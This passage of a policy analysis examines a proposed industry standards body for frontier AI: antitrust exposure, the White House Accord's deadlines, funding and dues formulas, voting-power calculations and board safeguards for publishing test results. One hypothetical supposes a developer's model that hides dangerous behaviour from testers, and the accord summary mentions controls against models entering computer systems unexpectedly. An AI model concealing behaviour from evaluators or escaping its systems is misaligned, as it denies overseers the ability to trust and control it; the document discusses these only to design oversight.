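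The working group had considered candidates from both political parties, according to Asianet Newsable. Candidates for chief executive included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, was reportedly on a shortlist for chair. Some of the companies' representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later, and leaders with government connections could help.

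None of these people appears to have accepted a post. In October a news aggregator reported that the authority had formally launched, but the companies do not seem to have confirmed it. The founders could have filed papers in Delaware without announcing them, so a corporation may exist despite the lack of a public launch.

The three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum and could have given it more authority. But Meta has a seat on the Forum's board, and a separate body would let them proceed without Meta. That may be partly why they chose to create a new one, although none of the reports gives this reason.

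### Whether open-model developers would be shut out

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs safeguards but said the dispute was over who writes the rules, who can take part and whose interests the rules protect.

Hassabis's tests would apply equally to open and closed models, but they could be harder for open models to pass, which gives open-model developers a particular reason to worry. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix or withdraw it after release, but a developer that has published its model cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. If a test gave credit for being able to fix faults later, closed models would have an advantage.

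That advantage could be fair, because a dangerous model is a greater risk if nobody can withdraw it. But companies that sell closed models would profit from a strict rule, so others should judge the evidence for it.

Several parts of Hassabis's proposal address this objection. Models below the threshold would be exempt, including those from start-ups and universities. Any organisation could become a recognised frontier developer by building a good enough model, and open-source developers would have representatives on the board.

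The exemption would protect small developers only until they became serious competitors. Once a firm's model reached the threshold, the firm would face tests that its established rivals had helped to write. This would make the board seats more important, but no report shows that the three companies have kept them in their plan.

Meta's objection has also become stronger since the summer, because the three companies now plan to found the body without a federal agency to review its rules. They could answer the objection by publishing the bylaws before the launch and giving outside directors a majority.

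### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

SEC supervision gives FINRA some protection from antitrust suits. The authority would begin without that supervision, so its founders would have to rely on the NCRPA's more limited help.

Amodei has called for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety coordination, while OpenAI believes the companies do not need one. Whether they need one depends largely on what they agree to do. OpenAI's view is persuasive for shared test methods and incident reports, because these leave each firm free to decide what to release and when.

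This argument is much less persuasive for a coordinated slowdown, which Hassabis included among the possible tasks of a federal body. A court might treat a slowdown as an illegal limit on output, even if it improved safety. If the companies want the option of an agreed pause, Amodei's case for a waiver is stronger.

A lawsuit already alleges an agreement to slow the improvement of AI models. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs in such a case must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just that competitors behaved alike. Plaintiffs could point out that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly supported Amodei's September call for a slower pace, and that three of the companies were already discussing a standards body.

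An executive can agree with a competitor's opinion without promising to act on it, and companies may lawfully meet to discuss standards. According to Stan, Altman later told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. A company that decides on its own to slow down does not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. The authority's founders would therefore be wise to keep minutes of their meetings and leave release dates off the agenda.

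The change from a federal body to a private one also affects who could sue. Under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors may lobby the government together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. That rule protected the companies when they asked for a federal body, but it gives much less protection to standards they write and apply themselves.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that holds electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential private safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against allowing plastic conduit. The steel makers argued that this counted as lobbying because many governments routinely adopted the code, but the Supreme Court disagreed. An open-model developer could cite the case if the authority's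 founders filled a committee with their own staff and approved a test that only closed models could pass. An auditor whom the authority refused to certify might also sue. Published criteria, balanced committees and a right of appeal would make both claims harder to win.

In June a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would offer more limited protection. National Law Review reports that the bill would extend the sharing of cybersecurity information between companies "outside of antitrust concerns". This could help the authority circulate warnings about attacks, but it would not obviously cover an agreement to delay a model.

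### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September, five days after The Information's story, Trump and the heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reported that the accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules.

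Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists what the companies agreed to do:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety;
- by the same day, announce how they will introduce internal controls, including controls to stop models entering computer systems in unexpected ways;
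- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls;
- by the same day, "aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance.

The report mentions no penalty for missing a date. Each company hires its own auditor, so the accord does not create a shared body or require the signatories to fund one. Unless the authority launches sooner than expected, the companies will have chosen their auditors before it can set any qualifications. It might then be awkward for the authority to adopt standards that its founders' auditors did not meet.

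Neither the accord nor the December meeting gives the companies antitrust protection. The president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing an agreement with them, and a promise from federal officials would not stop customers or state governments from suing. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that this would not have given them immunity, because Congress had not given the officials power to grant it.

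The commitments themselves carry little antitrust risk because each company can meet them without agreeing anything with the others. This independence may also explain why Meta signed the accord after opposing an industry regulator. Zuckerberg could more easily accept an auditor that Meta hires than a standards body that its competitors control. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. Binding rules would still not protect a separate agreement among the companies from antitrust law unless Congress provided for it.

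### The federal testing centre

The US government already has a body that tests frontier models. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and it has since become CAISSI. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it examine their models before release.

Congress allowed up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year to establish the centre. INPO had almost ten times as much in 2010. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The centre's funding may have changed since fiscal 2024, but some members of the authority's working group still considered it too weak in September 2026.

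The centre is more independent of developers than the planned authority would be, because developers do not pay for the centre or choose its managers. It also has easier access to the government's classified knowledge, which matters when testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Hassabis recognised this when he proposed that federal agencies and national laboratories take part in tests that affect national security.

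The centre has little independence from the administration. The Commerce Department created it without a specific statute and can change its leaders and priorities. A developer might also hesitate to show an unreleased model to a government that had recently restricted two of Anthropic's models. The draft House bill would establish the centre by law. Large developers would have to report serious incidents to it, within 24 hours in the most severe cases, and be audited by independent verification organisations under the centre. The centre's staff would have a clearer legal basis for their work, although Congress would still control the budget.

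The public and private bodies might also draw on the same few experts. Paul Christiano, a researcher who advises the centre, recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and the working group reportedly saw him as a possible scientific adviser to the authority. If he held all three positions, he could help set standards for OpenAI while helping to govern its foundation and advising the public body that examines the company. The authority would need rules to keep advisers out of decisions about firms they were connected to.

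The working group's main argument for in-house testing is that the federal centre lacks resources, so a larger federal budget would considerably weaken the case for it. But even with more money, the centre could not demand a model from a developer that refused to share it unless Congress gave it that power.

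## Who pays

The founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information, but they have not published a funding rule. Taha's *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* reports that Hassabis expected industry money to pay for skilled staff and the computing for large-scale tests. He did not say how the firms should split the costs. Earlier bodies split theirs in very different ways.

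### The funding rules compared

| Body | Price of joining | Regular payments | Commitment | Public money | If a payer stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | $500,000 at first | A fee for each programme the firm chose | Firms could leave before the programmes ended | None at first; almost 40 per cent by the mid-1990s | It keeps its share but loses new results from the programme |
| MWCC | An equal part of about $1 billion | An equal part of the running costs | Not public | None | Not public |
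| INPO | Not public | Dues per reactor | Not public | None beyond the dues of publicly owned utilities | A utility that leaves may lose its insurance |
| SEMATECH | No separate fee reported | 1 per cent of chip sales, from $1 million to $15 million | Four years, then two years' notice | Up to half of research costs, until 1996 | Matching money could fall too |
| Frontier Model Forum | No separate fee reported | Probably about $500,000 a firm | At least three years | None reported | Not public |
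| Natcast | No separate fee reported | Members' fees, but nearly all its money was federal | Federal funding expected until 2034 | Up to $7.4 billion promised | Natcast closed within weeks |
| FINRA | An application fee | Fees on revenue, staff and trading | As long as the firm trades for the public | None | FINRA can suspend or cancel its membership |
| PCAOB | None for the companies that pay | A levy, mostly by market value | As long as the company is listed | None, but the levy is compulsory | No auditor may sign a clean opinion on its accounts |

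MCC and SEMATECH both received public money, but on different terms. *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (National Academies, 1992) describes MCC's budget of about $55 million a year as still almost entirely private. Government money became important over the next few years. Some of it was fees from agencies that had joined as associates, such as the National Security Agency, and MCC won the rest in open competition, according to Texas Monthly. Most of it therefore paid for particular projects, whereas SEMATECH's grants supported the whole laboratory. Tech Monitor reported that the chipmakers wanted the government to commit for six years, but Congress provided the money year by year.

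Members can also end up paying more than the initial price of joining. When the oil companies committed their $1 billion to MWCC, ConocoPhillips' *New Oil Spill Containment System to Protect Gulf of Mexico* said that maintenance, operations and vessel contracts would add to that cost.

### Five firms and a $250 million budget

Suppose five hypothetical developers need $250 million a year for a shared laboratory. That is slightly more than SEMATECH's 1991 budget, unadjusted for inflation, and more than 80 times the Frontier Model Forum's yearly revenue. The percentages in the table are each firm's dues as a share of its revenue.

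| Firm | Yearly revenue | Equal dues | Proportional dues | Proportional, with a $75 million ceiling and a $10 million floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $50 million (0.083%) | $120 million (0.2%) | $75 million (0.13%) |
| B | $40 billion | $50 million (0.13%) | $80 million (0.2%) | $75 million (0.19%) |
| C | $15 billion | $50 million (0.33%) | $30 million (0.2%) | $58.7 million (0.39%) |
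| D | $8 billion | $50 million (0.63%) | $16 million (0.2%) | $31.3 million (0.39%) |
| E | $2 billion | $50 million (2.5%) | $4 million (0.2%) | $10 million (0.5%) |

Equal dues are simple, but E would pay a share of its revenue 30 times as large as A's. Dues proportional to revenue would remove that difference, but A would then pay almost half the budget.

Under the third rule, A and B pay the ceiling and E pays the floor, which raises $160 million. C and D split the other $90 million in proportion to their revenue. Compared with purely proportional dues, A and B together save $50 million. The middle firms, C and D, cover most of that saving, and their bills almost double. They might still accept the rule, because a laboratory that gets half its money from A may find it hard to criticise A's models.

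The founders could not simply copy an existing scale. Under SEMATECH's formula, 1 per cent of revenue would be $20 million even for E, the smallest firm. That is above the formula's $15 million ceiling, so all five firms would pay $15 million and the laboratory would collect only $75 million. SEMI, a trade association for the chip industry's suppliers, charges by bands of revenue. The top band in SEMI (2019) began at $2.5 billion, so A, B, C and D would all have paid the same.

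They would also have to decide which revenue counts. SEMATECH counted only semiconductor sales. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so dues based on total revenue would charge it heavily for a business that existed long before its AI models. Dues based on AI revenue alone would require someone to decide how much of a search engine's income comes from AI. The members would also have to choose which year's revenue to use. If E's revenue tripled to $6 billion and dues were based on the previous year's figure, E would still pay $4 million while competing as a much larger firm.

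### If the largest firm leaves

If A leaves under proportional dues and the rate stays at 0.2 per cent, the laboratory's income falls by 48 per cent, from $250 million to $130 million. If the budget instead stays at $250 million, the other four must each pay 1.92 times as much as before. B would then owe about $154 million, or 62 per cent of the budget, and would have a strong reason to leave too.

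A ceiling makes the first departure less damaging, since A's exit would then cost $75 million instead of $120 million. But B would already be paying the ceiling, so it would not help fill the gap. To keep the full budget under the same ceiling and floor, C and D would each have to pay $75 million, and E's bill would rise from $10 million to $25 million. The founders would probably have to raise the ceiling or cut the work.

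A three-year commitment would delay the loss. If A decided to leave after one year, it would still owe about $240 million for the remaining two, and the laboratory could use that time to recruit members or finish projects. However, if every firm's commitment ended on the same day, the whole budget would be in doubt. A rolling two-year notice period, like SEMATECH's, avoids a single expiry date.

A reserve fund would let the laboratory shrink gradually. With $120 million in reserve and $130 million a year in dues, it could spend $210 million in the first year after A stopped paying and $170 million in the second. From the third year, it would have only its dues. To build that reserve during the three committed years, it would have to collect $40 million a year on top of its budget, an increase of 16 per cent. A would have paid almost half of the reserve, so the founding agreement should bar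 a departing member from reclaiming its share.

A notice period or a promise to pay gives little protection when a member runs out of money. Samsung and LG left I300I, SEMATECH's programme on larger wafers, because of financial difficulties. Semiconductor Digest quoted the programme's vice president as saying that they would otherwise have taken part. SEMATECH kept the dues secret, but the combined budget of about $80 million averages roughly $5.3 million for each of the 15 members. Both companies cut this spending even though it was small for their size. MCC's members had done the same when the mainframe business collapsed. AI developers that sell similar products may also have bad years at the same time, which is a good reason for the research body to keep a reserve as well as getting promises from its members.

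### Collecting an unpaid bill

A shareholder that has paid for its shares in full normally owes the corporation nothing more. MCC therefore needed separate promises from its owners to fund research. The founders of an LLC can instead include a capital call in the operating agreement, which requires each owner to pay in more when the board demands it. Delaware's statute lets the agreement penalise an owner that refuses, for instance by reducing its interest or forcing it to sell.

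Suppose A to E each own 20 per cent of an LLC and have each paid in $50 million. The board calls for another $50 million from each, E refuses, and the other four cover E's part by paying $62.5 million each. If ownership follows the money paid in, E's interest falls to 10 per cent and each of the others rises to 22.5 per cent. This *dilution* is a serious threat when the interest is worth money. But an interest in a safety laboratory that never pays a dividend is worth little except for the vote and the research that come with it, so E might accept the smaller interest and keep its $50 million.

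A nonprofit can sue for unpaid dues, but its usual remedy is to end the membership. Under the bylaws of one group within SEMI, membership ends automatically when a member misses the payment deadline, whereas a member accused of misconduct gets at least 15 days' notice before a suspension. Si2, which develops standards for chip design, gives members 30 days to pay an invoice and offers no refunds. Under Si2's *DTMC DFMC Agreement* (2017), a firm that leaves keeps its licences to specifications approved before it left, and the licences it granted to others also continue.

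Si2's rule would suit a safety body well. A former member could keep using the tests it had helped pay for, and the others would not have to rebuild any test that contained its technology. Losing access to new results and warnings would put more pressure on a developer to pay, but its customers and the public would share the risk. A better rule might be to stop scheduled services to a firm that owes money but still send it urgent warnings.

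Firms cannot opt out of a compulsory levy. To escape the PCAOB's, a company would have to leave the public markets. The law limits the total the board can collect to its recoverable budget expenses (SEC, 2024). SEC chair Paul Atkins said in January 2026 that the fee "functions as a tax", according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). AI developers could not impose such a charge on their competitors by agreement, so it would require a statute.

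A levy makes collection more certain, but a supervisor can still reduce the amount. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) puts the PCAOB's fee at $306.0 million, of which public companies owe $280.3 million and brokers $25.7 million. The fee was 18.4 per cent lower than the year before, but the PCAOB's budget fell by only about half as much, so it presumably planned to cover the difference from reserves and other income.

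### How tax changes the cost

The federal corporate income tax rate is 21 per cent, so a profitable firm that deducts $50 million of dues to an industry association saves $10.5 million. Firms can generally deduct a compulsory levy as a business expense too. A developer that is losing money gets no immediate benefit, but it may be able to use the deduction against later profits.

An owner cannot deduct what it pays for shares. It treats the payment as the cost of the shares and may claim a loss if it later sells them for less or the company fails. The company can deduct its research spending, but with almost no income, it gains little from the deduction. Five equal owners also cannot set the company's losses against their own profits, because a consolidated tax return requires at least 80 per cent ownership.

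The owners can avoid this in two ways. An LLC taxed as a partnership passes its deductions through to its owners, and since a 2025 change in the law they can generally deduct research done in the United States immediately instead of over five years. Alternatively, the company can charge its owners for research, as MCC did, instead of selling them more shares. The owners can then normally deduct the fees, and the company pays tax only on any fees it does not spend.

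Charitable gifts have become less attractive to large companies. Since the start of 2026, a corporation can deduct only the part of its gifts that exceeds 1 per cent of its taxable income, up to a limit of 10 per cent. If A had a taxable income of $15 billion and made no other gifts, it could not deduct any of a $120 million gift to a charity for safety research. A could claim the payment as a business expense if it expected a proportionate commercial return, but the charity would then appear to be serving A.

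The research tax credit slightly favours nonprofits. A firm that pays an outside organisation for qualifying research can normally count 65 per cent of the payment towards the credit. It can count 75 per cent if the recipient is a tax-exempt charity or association that primarily conducts scientific research and does the work for several unrelated firms. Private foundations do not qualify for the higher rate, and a body that mainly wrote standards probably would not either.

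### Computing time, models and staff

Developers may prefer to pay partly with assets they already own. BP did this when it joined MWCC and offered its containment equipment to every company operating in the Gulf, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP to join industry's proposed marine well containment group* (2010). Such equipment has a purchase price and a replacement cost, which partners can use as starting points for negotiating its value.

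Computing time is harder to value because it has several prices. Suppose member A owes $120 million in dues and offers 20 million hours on its AI chips. At a list price of $5 an hour, the offer would cover $100 million of the dues. But the hours might cost A only $2 each to supply, and the laboratory could perhaps rent similar ones elsewhere for $3. The fairest credit is probably the $60 million the laboratory saves on rent, or less if A can interrupt the work whenever its own customers need the chips. The laboratory should also accept only as much computing time as it would otherwise have bought, since it needs cash for salaries.

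Setting the credit may require information about A's costs, and under the NCRPA competitors should not exchange that information without good reason. An outside accountant, like the one who certified payments to SEMATECH, could examine the figures and tell the other members only the amount of the credit. If a government matched the dues, accuracy would matter even more, because overvaluing a contribution by $10 million could draw an extra $10 million of public money. The members would also need to agree on security, because a firm that supplies the computers might be able to see a test of a rival's unreleased model.

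It would be a mistake to give a developer credit toward its bill for providing access to an unreleased model. That access has no market price and costs the developer little to supply for a test. The credit would also let the developer settle part of its bill by submitting to the inspection that the body exists to carry out. The founders could instead make access a condition of membership and give credit only for ordinary use of released models, at the price a large customer pays.

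Staff on loan are easier to value because their employer already pays them. SEMATECH reimbursed members for salaries, so lending an engineer did not reduce a firm's dues. Reimbursement is more complicated for AI developers, which often pay researchers largely in shares. If a researcher earned $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in shares, a body that repaid only the salary would leave the employer with most of the cost. The employer would then be tempted to send someone it could spare, as MCC's members did. Even so, McRary wanted MCC to return to borrowing staff because he thought SEMATECH did it well. A shared AI body could repay the full cost up to a published limit, but only for researchers it had chosen.

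## Who owns and who decides

The largest funder of a shared body does not always control it. The Pentagon, for example, was SEMATECH's largest funder but did not control it. Founders can decide ownership, votes and rights to results separately, and the earlier bodies combined them in different ways.

| Body | Owners | Votes and board seats | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | The shareholder firms | One seat per shareholder | The firms that funded the programme |
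| MWCC | Ten oil companies at first, in equal parts | One equal vote per owner | Any operator can use the equipment, as a member or for a fee per well |
| INPO | Nobody | Utilities' chief executives hold most seats | Chief executives and the insurer see the grades; all plants get the lessons |
| SEMATECH | Nobody | One seat per member and one for suppliers; no vote for the Pentagon | Members first, with the Pentagon on a member's terms |
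| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody | One director per member | Briefs are public; warnings go to members |
| Natcast | Nobody | Federal agencies had six of the seven votes on the committee that approved its plans | Members, through reports and use of facilities |
| FINRA | Nobody | Members elect seven of the 16 to 25 governors | It does no joint research |
| PCAOB | Nobody | The SEC appoints all five members | The public, except for criticisms that a firm fixes within a year |
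| Standards Authority | Not public | Not public | Not public |

MCC's shareholders had equal rights to its results but did not benefit equally. In 1986 there were 21 of them, and Inman told the Los Angeles Times that he saw "21 different approaches" to using the research. A few firms had set up ways to bring the technology in, but he saw no sign of this at many of the others.

### Shares, payments and memberships

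Equal shares give large and small owners the same vote. According to a presentation by the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC), its ten owners accounted for 70 per cent of the deepwater wells drilled in the Gulf of Mexico between 2007 and 2009. Each owner had a tenth of the votes, however many wells it had drilled. Large firms may accept this if they mainly want the body to exist, but they give up the power to protect their larger interest in it.

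If firms instead receive shares in proportion to what they pay, those that pay more have more control. This is the default in a corporation and also in a Delaware LLC, where the owners vote in proportion to their interest in the profits.

A nonstock corporation has members instead of stockholders, so it can separate votes from money. Delaware has no separate statute for these corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2019), most rules about stockholders apply to members. Delaware Litigation (2012) reports that a judge called this a "translator provision". Each member has one vote by default, but the founders can tie votes to dues or create nonvoting members.

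Whoever chooses the members of a jointly owned research body can control everything else. *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) concerned a family foundation worth $195 million, of which Fred Kirby was the only surviving member. He elected his wife and children as members, kept this secret for two years, then used their votes to replace his siblings on the board. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the change because the foundation's certificate of incorporation, its main founding document, gave members that power. If a bare majority of five AI developers could admit new members, three of them could bring in allies and permanently outvote the other two.

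### What a majority stake changes

Under American accounting rules, a company that holds more than half the votes in another usually *consolidates* it, which means reporting all of the other company's assets, debts and costs with its own. A company that holds 20 to 50 per cent of the votes usually reports only its share of the other's profit or loss.

If the five hypothetical developers, A to E, bought shares in proportion to their dues, A would hold 48 per cent. If D then left and the company cancelled D's shares, A's holding would rise to 51 per cent. A could then win every ordinary vote alone and would probably have to consolidate the laboratory. Accountants might require this even at 48 per cent, because the test for a company that cannot finance itself without its owners' support depends on who directs its main activities and who bears its losses. A might avoid consolidation even with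 a majority if the other owners could veto the yearly budget.

Another $250 million of costs hardly matters to a firm with $60 billion in revenue. But the laboratory would now be A's subsidiary, so the other firms would have good reason to hesitate before sending it their unreleased models. A nonprofit's members have no equity to report.

Buying a stake well below a majority can trigger merger review. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires firms to notify the federal antitrust agencies before a large acquisition and usually to wait 30 days. For a corporation, the duty to file depends mainly on the value of the voting shares the buyer will hold, and the basic threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million. A firm could buy $120 million of shares without filing, but a second purchase a year later could take it over the threshold. In an LLC, a firm generally has to file only if it gains a right to at least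 half of the profits, or at least half of the assets on dissolution. Founders who set up a tax-exempt charity or association do not have to file. The agencies can still challenge an acquisition of any size that may substantially lessen competition.

### Voting power among the five firms

A firm's percentage of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The *Banzhaf index* measures influence by how often a firm's vote could decide the outcome. A firm has a swing when a group of firms voting yes wins with that firm's vote but would lose without it. The index is the firm's swings, counted over all possible groups, divided by the total swings of all the firms. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, used this method in the 1960s to show that three of the six members of a New York county board could never change the outcome of an ordinary vote.

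Suppose each firm has one vote per dollar of dues, and a proposal needs more than half of the $250 million. Under proportional dues, A pays $120 million, B $80 million, C $30 million, D $16 million and E $4 million. Without E, eight coalitions win:

| Winning coalition | Combined dues | Firms with a swing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | $200 million | A, B |
| A, C | $150 million | A, C |
| A, D | $136 million | A, D |
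| B, C, D | $126 million | B, C, D |
| A, B, C | $230 million | A |
| A, B, D | $216 million | A |
| A, C, D | $166 million | A |
| A, B, C, D | $246 million | None |

A has six of the twelve swings, or 50 per cent. B, C and D have two each, or 16.7 per cent, although B pays five times as much as D. The other eight winning coalitions are these same coalitions with E added, and they have the same swings. E never has a swing. Even A and E together have only $124 million, just under half.

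With the $75 million ceiling and $10 million floor, A and B pay $75 million each, C pays $58.7 million, D $31.3 million and E $10 million. Any two of A, B and C now have a majority, and no coalition wins without two of them, so A, B and C each have a third of the power and D and E have none. Compared with proportional dues, D pays almost twice as much and loses all its power. B pays $5 million less, and its power doubles.

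If each of the five firms has one vote, any three can win. There are ten winning coalitions of three firms, five of four and one of all five. Only the coalitions of three contain swings, meaning members whose departure would make the coalition lose. Each firm belongs to six of these coalitions, so it has 6 of the 30 swings, or 20 per cent.

| Voting rule | Smallest winning coalitions | A | B | C | D | E |
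|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes equal to proportional dues | AB, AC, AD, BCD | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0 |
| Votes equal to dues with ceiling and floor | AB, AC, BC | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| One vote each | Any three firms | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Three firms that also pay more than half of proportional dues | A with any two others; BCD | 33.3% | 18.5% | 18.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |

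Equal votes would be hard to combine with proportional dues, because C, D and E could outvote A and B while paying only a fifth of the budget. The double test in the last row is a possible compromise. Thirteen coalitions pass it: the 11 that contain A and at least two other firms, and B, C and D with or without E. A has 9 of the 27 swings, B, C and D have 5 each, and E has 3. A cannot win with a single partner, and E gains some influence.

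When votes are tied to dues, one firm's growth can also increase another's power. If E, the smallest firm, tripled its revenue to $6 billion and dues stayed at 0.2 per cent, E would pay $12 million. B, C and D would no longer have a majority together, so A could win with the support of any one other firm. E's growth would thus raise A's power from 50 to about 64 per cent.

The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is unrealistic if A and B sell similar products and usually agree. The Shapley–Shubik index, which is calculated from every order in which the firms could join a coalition, gives the same percentages for the first three rules. Both indices measure only relative power, so if every decision needed all five firms to agree, each firm would still score 20 per cent, although the body might rarely decide anything.

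### What directors owe, and to whom

A firm can generally use its votes as a shareholder or member in its own interest, but a firm with control has less freedom to do so. In *Oberly*, the court held that a controlling member owed the foundation duties much like those of a controlling shareholder. Board members appointed by firms owe duties to the research body whether or not their firm has control, unless an LLC agreement releases them.

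In a Delaware corporation, directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and all its shareholders, not to the firm that nominated them. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* explains that disloyal directors often have a financial conflict or act for reasons other than the corporation's best interests. A job with a member firm can easily create such a conflict. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), two UOP directors also sat on the board of its majority owner, Signal. They used UOP's information to study what Signal could afford to pay for the remaining shares, and did not show the study to UOP's outside directors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that sitting on both boards did not reduce their duty to UOP.

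A charity's directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose. *Oberly* described this as a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". *Bishop Gassis v Corkery* (2014), a case about a relief charity for Sudan, added that directors owe their duties to the people the charity helps, not to its members as such.

The position of an industry association is less certain. Zurn (2023), in *Chen v. Taipei American School Foundation*, asked for further argument on whether the directors of a nonstock corporation that ran a school owed duties to its members. An association's directors certainly owe duties to the corporation, but the corporation's purpose is to serve an industry, and silence may sometimes be in that industry's interest.

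In an LLC, managers have similar duties by default, but the agreement can reduce or remove them. It cannot remove the *implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing*, which stops a party from arbitrarily defeating what everyone plainly expected from the agreement. Courts apply this covenant narrowly.

Suppose the laboratory finds that B's new model hides dangerous behaviour from testers. Publishing the result would delay its launch, and one of B's vice-presidents sits on the laboratory's board. If the laboratory is a corporation, she should disclose the conflict and leave the vote to the other directors. She would breach her duty of loyalty if she blocked publication to protect B's sales.

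However, the other four directors may also want to keep the result private, because the laboratory will test their employers' models next. If those employers and B own all the shares and agree not to publish, no shareholder will object. In a charity, the state attorney general could still sue, as Delaware's did in *Oberly*. But courts defer to directors' reasonable decisions, and the board could argue that publication would help attackers. In an LLC, the agreement might even let the vice-president vote as B instructs.

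Her duties also cover what she learns about competitors. *Oberly* repeated the rule that a director may not profit from confidential information, even if the corporation loses nothing. She should therefore not tell B that a failed test will delay C's launch. The duty of loyalty is much more effective at preventing such misuse than at making a reluctant board publish.

### Safeguards for unwelcome results

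An independent director can vote to publish without harming an employer. Axios reported that Hassabis wanted a majority-independent board for his proposed standards body. On a board with five company directors and two independent ones, the independent directors would need two company votes to publish B's result, whereas six independent directors would outnumber the company directors and need none.

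Who appoints the independent directors matters just as much, because firms that choose them can replace a troublesome one. Anthropic has given outsiders the power to appoint a majority of its board, through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. A shared body could make a scientific academy a special class of member, with the sole right to elect and remove the independent directors.

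An outside appointer also needs a deadline for filling empty seats. The Kirby foundation's certificate set a minimum of three members and required the existing ones to fill vacancies "as soon as practicable", yet Fred Kirby served as the only member for eleven years. The court agreed that this was too long, but he had filled the seats by then, so there was no remedy left to order. A shared body could let a second appointer fill any seat that stays empty for 60 days.

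Reserved matters, which need a larger majority than usual, mainly protect the firms from one another. They suit a capital call or a change of purpose. If each of the five firms has one vote, 16 of the 32 possible combinations of yes and no votes pass a proposal by simple majority. Only 6 pass it if four firms must agree, and only 1 if all five must. A larger majority helps protect firms against a surprise bill, but under the four-firm rule any two firms could block publication of a test result. If votes are proportional to dues, any threshold above 52 per cent gives firm A a veto, because the other four firms' $130 million in dues gives them only 52 per cent of the votes. The founders should therefore keep publication off the list of reserved matters.

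A separate research committee could choose what to study and approve the results without asking the board. Under Delaware law, a board can normally take back power that it has delegated, so the founders would have to give the committee its powers in the certificate of incorporation. They should also fix its budget for several years, because otherwise the board could block research by refusing to pay for it.

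The most direct safeguard is to give the laboratory a right to publish that requires no vote and that no member can veto. Each firm would accept this right in the membership contract. After a test, the laboratory would send the developer a draft and allow, say, 30 days to correct errors, identify trade secrets and start fixing any faults. A neutral expert would settle disputes over what to cut. The laboratory would then publish what it had tested and found, without details that could help an attacker. Similarly, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in its own and other companies' software, usually gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes even if the company has not fixed it.

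Firms may disclose less to a body that has the right to publish. That right could therefore cover formal tests of models close to release, while reports of near misses stay confidential.

All four safeguards depend on which document the founders put them in. In *Bishop Gassis v Corkery*, the charity's bylaws made the bishop chairman until his "retirement or resignation", but a majority of the directors could repeal that bylaw, and did. The judge added that past votes by improperly elected directors could still stand, so a later lawsuit may not undo their decisions.

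The certificate of incorporation is safer than the bylaws because a bylaw that conflicts with it is invalid, as *Oberly* confirmed. But the board of a Delaware nonstock corporation can amend the certificate without asking the members, unless the certificate requires their consent. In the Taipei school case, the board used such an amendment to take away parents' right to vote on the bylaws. Zurn allowed a parent's claim that this broke Delaware law, since the parents still elected directors. The founders of an AI body could avoid such a dispute by having the certificate require the academy's consent to any change in the publication right.

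### Whether outsiders know enough

Company directors could object that most people who understand frontier models work for the developers, and that outsiders see only what the developers show them. Hassabis's answer was to recruit Turing Award winners and other credentialed experts, who would understand the field but perhaps not the latest unreleased models. SiliconANGLE reported that he expected companies to supply most of the infrastructure and technical talent, so even an independent board would rely on them for much of its evidence.

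Anthropic's trust has the same difficulty. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. In October 2026 it added Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist. All three have experience weighing evidence and risk, but none is known for building AI models.

The objection supports including company engineers in the discussion, but it is a weak reason to give their employers control. B's engineers may know the model best, but B also has the most to lose if a test result is published. A director can decide whether to publish a result without being able to run the test. The laboratory's staff can explain what they found and how sure they are, and B's engineers can respond in writing. If the two sides disagree, the independent directors can ask a second laboratory to repeat the test.

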